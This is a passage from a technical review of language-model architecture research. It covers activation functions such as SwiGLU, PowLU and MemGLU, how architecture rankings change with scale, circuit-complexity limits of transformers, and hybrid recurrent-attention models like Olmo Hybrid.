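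Only two of the improvements were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. One of them, a rearrangement of the normalisation, failed to train at 3 billion parameters with each of the three random seeds. A design that improves a model at one size may therefore not train at another.

Changing the nonlinear function inside attention did far more damage than changing the one inside the MLP. Attention normally uses the softmax function, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Replacing softmax with a sigmoid raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut average accuracy from 48% to 32%, so comparing loss alone would have missed most of the harm.

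In *Training nGPT*, Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026) found a larger difference between SwiGLU and squared ReLU. They trained models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, each combining attention with another type of sequence layer. SwiGLU had the lower loss at every size. Its training loss was 0.42% lower for the smallest model and 0.99% lower for the largest, though the gap did not grow with every increase in size. On held-out text, its loss was 0.38% lower for the smallest model and 0.82% lower for the largest.

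Loss in these models falls slowly as compute C grows, roughly as C^(−0.054), so lowering it by 1% takes about 1.01^(1/0.054), or 1.2, times the compute. SwiGLU also ran up to 5% slower, and Loshchilov and Ginsburg put its net advantage at 15–20%. That is close to the gain over GELU that Gundlach and colleagues measured in a model thousands of times smaller.

The two studies from 2026 differ on whether squared ReLU is worse than SwiGLU. Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy at one main size, where the difference may be noise, while Loshchilov and Ginsburg measured loss and found it lower with SwiGLU six times. But their networks also keep all weight vectors at a fixed length, and the original experiments with that method used SwiGLU, so the method may favor it.

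### Stability and speed

An activation function can also be useful without lowering the loss. A SwiGLU unit multiplies two signals, g and u, so its output is very large when both are large. If both are 100, the output is about 10,000. Such values cause trouble in FP8, an eight-bit number format that saves time and memory but covers a limited range.

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PowLU*, designed a gate that grows more slowly. For positive g, it replaces Swish(g) with

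g^(3/(√g + 1)) / (1 + e^(−g)).

At g = 4 the exponent is 1, and the two gates are equal. At g = 100 the exponent is 0.27, so the gate is about 3.5 instead of 100, and the unit outputs about 350 instead of 10,000. For very large signals, the output grows almost in proportion to u alone.

PowLU and SwiGLU gave nearly identical losses in models with 26 to 368 million active parameters (those used for any one token). At 124 billion total parameters, the PowLU model scored higher on 12 of 17 benchmarks, mostly by small margins. PowLU's clearer benefit was stability in a large FP8 training run, where the SwiGLU model's loss began to jump after about 76,000 steps. Capping SwiGLU's values delayed the jumps but did not prevent them, while PowLU had none over the period shown.

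SwiGLU was also stable in a 16-bit format, so the instability came from the combination of function and number format. The test was limited because Jiang and colleagues switched an existing SwiGLU model to the other functions partway through training. The test supports using PowLU to stabilize low-precision training, but it doesn't show that a model learns more from the same data with PowLU.

Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, tested whether the gate needs to keep growing as its input g increases. Their function, MemGLU, uses a gate proportional to tanh(g)/cosh(g), which peaks near g = 0.88 and then falls back towards zero. They trained MemGLU and SwiGLU models in pairs, with the same initial weights and data order. MemGLU's loss was 0.11% lower than SwiGLU's with 9 million parameters and 0.12% higher with 30 million. At each size, the difference had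 the same sign in all three pairs.

They also removed the large positive gate values from trained SwiGLU models, which raised the loss by 0.40 in the smaller model and 0.96 in the larger one. These models relied on large gate values, yet models trained without them from the start did about as well. A higher loss after removing part of a trained network therefore does not prove that the part was necessary for learning. Training can adapt the weights to a different gate, at least at these small sizes.

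In the 30-million-parameter experiment, MemGLU processed about 10% less text per second than SwiGLU and used 19% more memory, because Ge and colleagues had no optimised code for it. Better code could close much of this gap. Compute-equivalent gain counts only arithmetic operations, so it does not reflect how fast a machine can carry them out. It also does not measure stability, which Gundlach and colleagues name as a benefit of several changes that save little compute.

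### Architectures whose ranking changes with scale

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared how ten architectures scale, using models with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They trained all the models on the same text, then fine-tuned them on 17 language tasks. The table covers five architectures at two sizes, roughly 210–250 million and 2.2–2.9 billion parameters. SuperGLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, and higher scores are better.

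| Design | Loss, medium | Loss, largest | SuperGLUE, medium | SuperGLUE, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 1.75 | 1.49 | 74.0 | 81.5 |
| Transformer with gated units | 1.71 | 1.49 | 74.5 | 82.9 |
| Evolved Transformer | 1.79 | 1.55 | 70.5 | 78.3 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 1.95 | 1.75 | 63.6 | 64.1 |
| MLP-Mixer | 1.90 | 1.61 | 58.1 | 58.9 |

An automated search designed the Evolved Transformer, which combines attention with convolutions. At the smallest size tested, with under 20 million parameters, its loss was 2.45, slightly better than the standard transformer's 2.47. At the largest size it was clearly worse, even though it used more compute per pass. Lightweight convolutions nearly matched the transformer at the smallest size, with a loss of 2.50, but were far worse at larger sizes. Someone who tested only small models could therefore pick the wrong architecture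 for large ones. The same problem arises with activation functions if their effect depends on scale.

The gated transformer's lead in loss disappeared at the largest size, whereas SwiGLU's lead over squared ReLU grew in the nGPT experiments. The two sets of experiments used different baselines, training methods and amounts of data, so it is unclear whether the benefit of gating generally grows or shrinks with scale.

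MLP-Mixer replaces attention with MLPs that combine information across positions. Tay and colleagues used it only in the encoder, the part of the network that reads the input. Its largest version predicted its training text as well as a standard transformer with 738 million parameters, with both reaching a loss of 1.61. But on the SuperGLUE tasks, the MLP-Mixer scored 58.9 and the transformer scored 78.3. Tay and colleagues suggest that such tasks often require comparing different parts of the input, which attention in the encoder makes easy.

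### How one loss predicts another

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, seem to contradict this. They examined how a model's loss on general text relates to its loss on test questions, using more than 6,000 saved stages of training from many models. The relation followed the formula

L_test − E_test ≈ K · (L_text − E_text)^κ,

where each E is the lowest loss that models trained on the given data could reach, and K and κ are fitted numbers. As training continues or the model grows, it moves down along the curve. If a change of design puts models on a different curve, then the same loss on text goes with a different loss on the test.

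Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially, but switching architectures hardly moved it, even between Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which carries a fixed-size state through the text as a recurrent network does. Model size and optimiser settings also made little difference. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that developers should choose data carefully for test performance and are free to choose the architecture for efficiency. They also suspect that current architectures have very similar inductive biases.

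These results give some support to jbetker's impression that models trained on the same data end up behaving alike. But the curves don't show how much compute a model needs to reach a given point. Suppose two architectures follow the same curve of test loss against text loss, but one needs 25 times as much compute to reach the same text loss. With equal compute, the less efficient architecture would end higher up the curve, with higher losses on both. The finding is therefore compatible with the large gap between LSTMs and transformers, which is a difference in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

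The conclusion that data matters far more than architecture is harder to reconcile with MLP-Mixer and sigmoid attention, where models with similar losses had very different abilities. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared architectures that developers already use successfully for language, so their sample may not have included designs that predict text well but do badly on tasks. They also measured the loss on correct answers, without fine-tuning, while the other two studies reported scores on the tasks themselves. Averaging over tests may also hide the lack of a particular skill in one architecture. Their conclusion is thus well supported for successful architectures and average test loss, but not for every design or every ability.

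### Learning from examples in the input

People often associate transformers with in-context learning, in which a model picks up a rule from examples in its input without any change to its weights. For instance, given the pairs 1 → 3, 2 → 5 and 3 → 7, it may continue 4 → 9. Attention seems well suited to this because it lets the model compare the new item directly with the earlier ones.

In-context learning does not require attention, however. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, found that MLPs, which have no attention, can learn in context on both regression tasks (where the answer is a quantity, as in the number example) and classification tasks (where it is a category). The universal approximation theorems allow for this, since the correct answer is a function of the examples and the new item together.

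An MLP also has trouble with text because every example must have the same length, and what the network learns about a word in the third position does not automatically apply to the same word in the thirtieth. Transformers and recurrent networks reuse their weights at every position, so they can process sequences of different lengths.

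## Tracking state over long sequences

The classical theorems apply to networks with a fixed number of inputs. A language model has to handle a ten-word question and a long report with the same weights, so those weights must implement a rule at every length.

### One network for every length

Transformers are universal approximators at any fixed length. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, proved this for functions that turn n tokens into n outputs. Each block of their transformer has only two attention heads of size one and a ReLU layer of four units. The ReLU layer applies the same weights to each position separately, so it can't by itself give the word "I" different outputs in "I am happy" and "I am Bob". Yun and colleagues showed that a stack of attention layers can give almost every token a number unique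 to that token and its sequence. The ReLU layers can then turn each number into the required output. Their theorem bounds the average error, and according to the review *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), later work extended such results to the worst-case error.

The theorem provides a different network for each sequence length n. Each position has its own learned code, so a network built for 100 tokens has no code for token 101. If each token is a list of d numbers, the network has nd inputs. By the counting argument for the grid of pyramids, the hardest targets then need a number of parameters that grows exponentially with n. Since each block has a fixed size, the network for these targets needs more blocks, and so more depth, as n grows.

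*Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* (Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré, 2026) proves that a single attention block followed by a single ReLU network can approximate a target at all lengths with one set of weights. The proof only covers sequences that sample a fixed stretch of time more finely as they get longer, such as a day's temperatures measured every hour, every minute or every second. As the sampling gets finer, neighbouring tokens become more alike, and the target must approach a limit.

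Text is different because a longer text adds new words instead of filling in between the old ones. Furuya and colleagues measured the largest difference between tokens a given distance apart. When the distance doubled, this difference grew by about 26% in a representation of weather data but by less than 1% in word embeddings of Wikipedia text, so adjacent words can differ about as much as distant ones.

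They also bounded the error after training on N sequences, assuming a perfect fit to the examples. The bound shrinks extremely slowly as N grows. When each token is a single number and the target has ordinary smoothness, increasing N from a million to a trillion lowers the bound by only about 14%.

### The shell game

In a shell game, a ball starts under the first of five cups in a row, someone repeatedly swaps two cups, and the player has to say where the ball ends up. The answer depends on the order of the swaps. If the first and second cups are swapped and then the second and third, the ball ends in third place, but in the opposite order it ends in second place. This is an example of state tracking, in which a series of actions changes the state of a small world. Following a chess game from a list of moves is another. With only two cups, the shell game reduces to parity, because the ball's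 position depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even.

One way to solve it is to combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the resulting rearrangements in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, but a transformer has the same number of layers for every input.

Complexity theory makes this comparison precise with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that work on bits. Two classes of problems matter here:

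- **TC⁰** contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve at every input length. Their gates can count, for instance by testing whether at least 40 of 100 inputs are 1, and the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input.
- **NC¹** contains the problems that circuits can solve with gates of at most two inputs if the depth may grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length.

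Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most researchers believe NC¹ is larger, but nobody has proved it. Parity is in TC⁰ because counting gates can compute it. The shell game with five cups is in NC¹, and Barrington proved in 1986 that every other problem in NC¹ can be translated into it. If a fixed-depth circuit of counting gates could solve the shell game at every length, the two classes would be equal.

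In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assumed that the network's numbers have precision proportional to the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to point to any position. Chiang strengthened the result in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) by allowing much higher precision. A transformer processes all positions at once, which makes it fast to train on long texts but also lets a fixed-depth circuit imitate it. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits.

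So if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no fixed-depth transformer can play the shell game correctly at every length. As *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) points out, any proof that a problem lies outside TC⁰ gives a limit on such transformers. This is compatible with the theorem by Yun and colleagues because their networks may become deeper as the sequence grows. Transformers may also still succeed in practice, because Merrill and Sabharwal's limit applies only to sufficiently long inputs and does not specify a length at which a particular model must fail.

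### Looking up an item in a long list

A recurrent network can easily track the cups in a shell game. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements, so the network can keep the current arrangement in its state and update it after each swap.

A recurrent network with a fixed-size state has trouble with recall. Suppose a program lists 1,000 bits and then looks up the 36th. There are 2^1000 possible lists, and because the lookup comes last, the network's state must be different for each one. A fixed-size state cannot take enough distinct values once the list is long enough, and this limit does not depend on any unproven conjecture. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token, and attention can pick out the right one, but the record takes much more memory. In the configuration of Olmo 3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, a full attention layer needs about 485 times as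 much memory for 32,000 tokens as a comparable recurrent layer needs for its state.

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, combined recurrent and attention layers. They considered a task in which five variables contain positions in a long list of bits, a series of swaps exchanges the variables' values, and the model must then output the bit at the position in the first variable. They proved that a hybrid can solve this task at every length. Its recurrent layers can follow the swaps, and attention can then look up the bit. Alternatively, attention can fetch all five bits first, and the recurrent layers can then swap them. A recurrent network alone cannot solve the task, and if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, neither can a transformer alone.

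A second theorem shows that hybrids given polynomially many extra blank tokens as working space can solve every problem in NC¹, such as evaluating a nested formula of ANDs and ORs. The attention layers carry out Barrington's translation into swaps, and the recurrent layers execute those swaps. Transformers with the same number of blank tokens can solve only problems in TC⁰.

### A matrix that swaps two items

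Older recurrent networks such as the LSTM apply a nonlinear function at every step, so training has to go through the text one token at a time. In a linear recurrent layer, each token multiplies the state by a matrix and adds something to it. Matrix products can be grouped in any way, like the swaps in the shell game, so a computer can process many tokens in parallel. But the matrices have to be expressive enough to track state. Those in Mamba, a well-known linear design, keep it within TC⁰, like transformers.

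Olmo Hybrid uses a layer called Gated DeltaNet, which updates its state S by

S_new = α · S · (I − 2β · k · kᵀ) + v · kᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, k is a unit vector, v is the new information to store, and α and β lie between 0 and 1. The layer computes k, v, α and β from the current token. The original design used β instead of 2β. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues introduced the factor of 2 in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024).

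To see what the factor does, take k = (1, −1)/√2 and let β be practically 1. Without the 2, the matrix in the brackets is

( ½ ½ )
( ½ ½ ),

which turns the pair (3, 7) into (5, 5). Both items become their average, and no later step can recover which was which. With the 2, the matrix is

( 0 1 )
( 1 0 ),

which turns (3, 7) into (7, 3), a swap.

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector whose direction it keeps or reverses. Both matrices leave (1, 1) unchanged, so each has an eigenvalue of 1. The other eigenvalue is 0 for the first matrix, which sends (1, −1) to zero, and −1 for the second, which reverses it to (−1, 1). The original layer can only shrink the difference between two items, so it cannot represent a swap. Allowing negative eigenvalues lets the layer reverse the difference, and restore it by swapping again, without adding parameters.

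### Tests on short programs

Merrill and colleagues tested the theory on small four-layer networks that read short Python-like programs and had to predict the final value. The hybrid had three recurrent layers followed by one attention layer. The table gives percent accuracy on 256 new programs per setting.

| Network | State tracking, 8 updates | State tracking, 128 updates | Recall, 128 bits | Both combined, 128 swaps and bits |
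|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 27.7 | 23.0 | 96.5 | 54.3 |
| Recurrent, with negative eigenvalues | 100 | 100 | 67.6 | 63.7 |
| Recurrent, without | 100 | 22.3 | 67.2 | 57.4 |
| Hybrid, with negative eigenvalues | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hybrid, without | 100 | 36.3 | 100 | 57.0 |
| Random guessing | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |

The pattern at 128 matches the theory's prediction, and removing the negative eigenvalues harms state tracking but not recall. The circuit limit concerns arbitrarily long inputs, so it cannot explain the transformer's failure on programs with only eight updates. The transformer probably failed to learn something it could represent, as networks often do with parity.

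The tests also show what the networks can learn under favourable conditions rather than how reliably they learn it. For the tasks with swaps, Merrill and colleagues included the variables' intermediate values in training and lengthened the programs in stages. For each design, they reported the training run that did best on the longest programs.

### Seven billion parameters

The main experiment compares Olmo Hybrid with Olmo 3, each with about 7 billion parameters and trained on about 6 trillion tokens. In Olmo 3, three of every four attention layers attend to only a limited window of earlier tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces these with Gated DeltaNet layers and keeps full attention in every fourth layer. Merrill and colleagues removed two of its 32 heads so that the two models had nearly the same size and training speed.

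Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's final loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and matched its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, with 49% fewer. These savings correspond to compute-equivalent gains of about 1.5 and 2.0, more than the gain of roughly 1.2 from SwiGLU. The table gives scores after the first stage of training and after two further stages, which used selected data and longer texts.

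| Test | Olmo 3, first stage | Hybrid, first stage | Olmo 3, final | Hybrid, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 30.9 | 32.4 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 66.2 | 70.0 |
| Multiple choice, other | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 80.4 |
| General questions | 68.5 | 66.8 | 72.5 | 72.9 |
| MMLU Pro (held out) | 31.2 | 35.7 | 37.2 | 41.7 |
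| LBPP, programming (held out) | 6.3 | 2.9 | 17.7 | 16.8 |
| DeepMind Math (held out) | 15.7 | 13.2 | 23.6 | 23.4 |

Code was one of the areas where the hybrid was behind after the first stage, and it never caught up on the held-out programming test. The theory suggests it should have gained on code, since running a program involves tracking variables. Its largest final gains were on multiple-choice questions.

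On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, the hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. More than half of this gap comes from a different treatment of position codes, since the hybrid scored 76.9 when both models used the same method. At 4,000 tokens, the hybrid did slightly worse than Olmo 3.

The hybrid also did worse relative to Olmo 3 after Merrill and colleagues trained both models to follow instructions. It scored 4.5 points higher on MMLU, but 10.1 on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition against 23.5 for Olmo 3. The training data had been developed for Olmo 3, and the hybrid's scores were sensitive to software settings, perhaps because rounding errors build up in the recurrent state, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss is due to the architecture.

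The comparison also does not fully isolate the effect of the architecture, because Olmo Hybrid used an improved mix of training texts and a different learning-rate schedule. Merrill and colleagues saw similar trends early in training with the old mix, but they did not train a full transformer under the new conditions.

### How certain the scaling advantage is

For a cleaner comparison, Merrill and colleagues trained transformers, hybrids and purely recurrent networks at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with identical data and optimiser settings. They fitted

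L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that would remain with unlimited resources.

The exponents did not differ detectably between the architectures, unlike those that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to LSTMs and transformers. Merrill and colleagues then set both exponents to 0.22 for all architectures, which allows more precise estimates of the other parameters. The data coefficient B was 83.7 for the hybrid (95% interval 80.2 to 87.1) and 94.9 for the transformer (88.7 to 102.0). To reach the same value of B/D^β, the hybrid needs (83.7/94.9)^(1/0.22), or about 56%, of the transformer's tokens.

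This is the clearest statistical result in the study, but B affects only one of the three terms. In the same fit, the hybrid's E was slightly higher, at 1.597 against 1.569, although the intervals overlap. At 7 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens, the three terms add up to about 2.20 for both architectures, so this fit predicts practically no advantage for the hybrid. The measured losses were 2.14 for Olmo Hybrid and 2.17 for Olmo 3. The fit with free exponents is much closer, at 2.14 and 2.16, but its individual coefficients are very uncertain.

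The projected savings come from that second fit. To reach a loss of 2.474, a transformer with 7 billion parameters would need 1.68 times as many tokens as a hybrid, and one with 70 billion would need 1.89 times as many. The 95% intervals for these ratios are 0.91 to 3.47 and 0.71 to 5.81. Both include values below 1, which would mean the hybrid needs more tokens. Of the six model sizes in the projection, only 3 billion parameters has an interval that excludes such values. The hybrid's advantage is well supported within the range of the experiments, up to about 10^20 arithmetic operations, but uncertain beyond it.

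### The case for more expressive architectures

Merrill and colleagues defend what they call the expressivity thesis, which holds that an architecture should be able to represent as many naturally occurring problems as possible, as long as gradient descent can train it and it can process long texts in parallel. They do not worry that such a flexible network will learn the wrong function, because they accept Wilson's view that flexible models can still be biased toward simple solutions.

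To explain why the ability to play shell games should help with multiple-choice questions, Merrill and colleagues extend a model of scaling in which language consists of many separate small tasks, a few common and most rare. The network learns a task once it has seen enough relevant examples, and each task it learns lowers the loss a little. They add the assumption that the architecture can express only some of the tasks. For the others, the network has to build something like a lookup table, which takes more examples and perhaps more parameters.

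In this model, a more expressive architecture has a lower loss at every scale. If the two kinds of task differ only in the number of examples they need, the exponents stay the same and only B changes. Suppose a hybrid can express every task, while a transformer cannot express 8% of them and needs 100 times as many examples for each of those. The transformer's B is then 1 + 0.08 × (100^0.22 − 1), or 1.14, times the hybrid's. The measured ratio is 1.13. The model makes the link plausible but doesn't confirm it, because many other combinations give the same ratio and nobody has measured what share of language a transformer cannot express.

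The ablation on text is harder to reconcile with the thesis. At 1 billion parameters, hybrids with and without negative eigenvalues scored 0.669 and 0.667 bits per byte on a set of mathematics, code and question-answering tasks, where lower is better. The transformer scored 0.682. Negative eigenvalues therefore made no visible difference to language modelling, although they had decided the results of the tests on swaps. Hybrids with Mamba layers scored 0.698, which fits the thesis because Mamba stays within TC⁰. But the thesis does not explain why adding Mamba layers should be worse than using attention alone.

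Merrill and colleagues acknowledge the possible conflict with their theory. They note that Gated DeltaNet might have other advantages in expressive power even without negative eigenvalues. Training stability is another possible explanation, since Olmo Hybrid's gradients showed fewer sudden jumps than Olmo 3's.

The image experiments raise a more general objection, since convolutional networks learned from limited data with the help of their restrictions. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves suggested in 2022 that the limits of parallel architectures might make learning easier, though they had no evidence for it.

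### Other hybrids in 2026

Many developers now combine attention with recurrent layers, but results from their models rarely isolate the effect of that combination. Falcon-H1, a hybrid similar in size to Olmo Hybrid, scored 65.7 on the mathematics tests to Olmo Hybrid's 55.1, but it was trained on different data and twice as many tokens. Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 use layers related to Gated DeltaNet, but without the negative eigenvalues that can help with state tracking.

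*FG²-GDN* (2026) compares several recurrent layers in hybrids with 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters, using the same ratio of three recurrent layers to one attention layer. Because all the models are hybrids, the comparison tests the choice of recurrent layer, not the advantage over transformers. The attention layers have no rotary position embeddings, so only the recurrent layers provide information about order.

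*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that in hybrid language models, attention retrieves information and the recurrent layers help determine which information it retrieves. This resembles Merrill and colleagues' proof, where recurrent layers compute a position and attention looks it up. It also suggests how recurrent layers could be useful in ordinary text that contains nothing like a shell game.

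### Writing down the intermediate steps

The circuit limit in Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem applies to a single pass through the network. It does not cover a chatbot that reasons step by step, because the chatbot reads its own earlier output. In the shell game, the transformer can write down the arrangement after each swap, so it has to apply only one swap at a time, which takes a fixed amount of work.

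*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that, with T intermediate steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can. In the experiments, writing out steps greatly improved accuracy on composing permutations, the general form of the shell game, especially for networks with few layers.

The reasoning steps have to form one sufficiently long chain. *Let Me Think!* (2025) studies the problem of deciding which of two points in a network is connected to a starting point. One long chain of reasoning can solve it. If a standard conjecture holds, a majority vote over polynomially many short chains does hardly better than guessing, because a circuit of fixed depth can simulate all the short chains in parallel.

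Step-by-step reasoning thus removes much of the hybrid's advantage in principle, but it is slower. A transformer that writes one arrangement per swap needs 1,000 consecutive steps for 1,000 swaps, whereas a hybrid can answer immediately after reading them. The transformer also has to learn to write the steps, as in the parity experiments.
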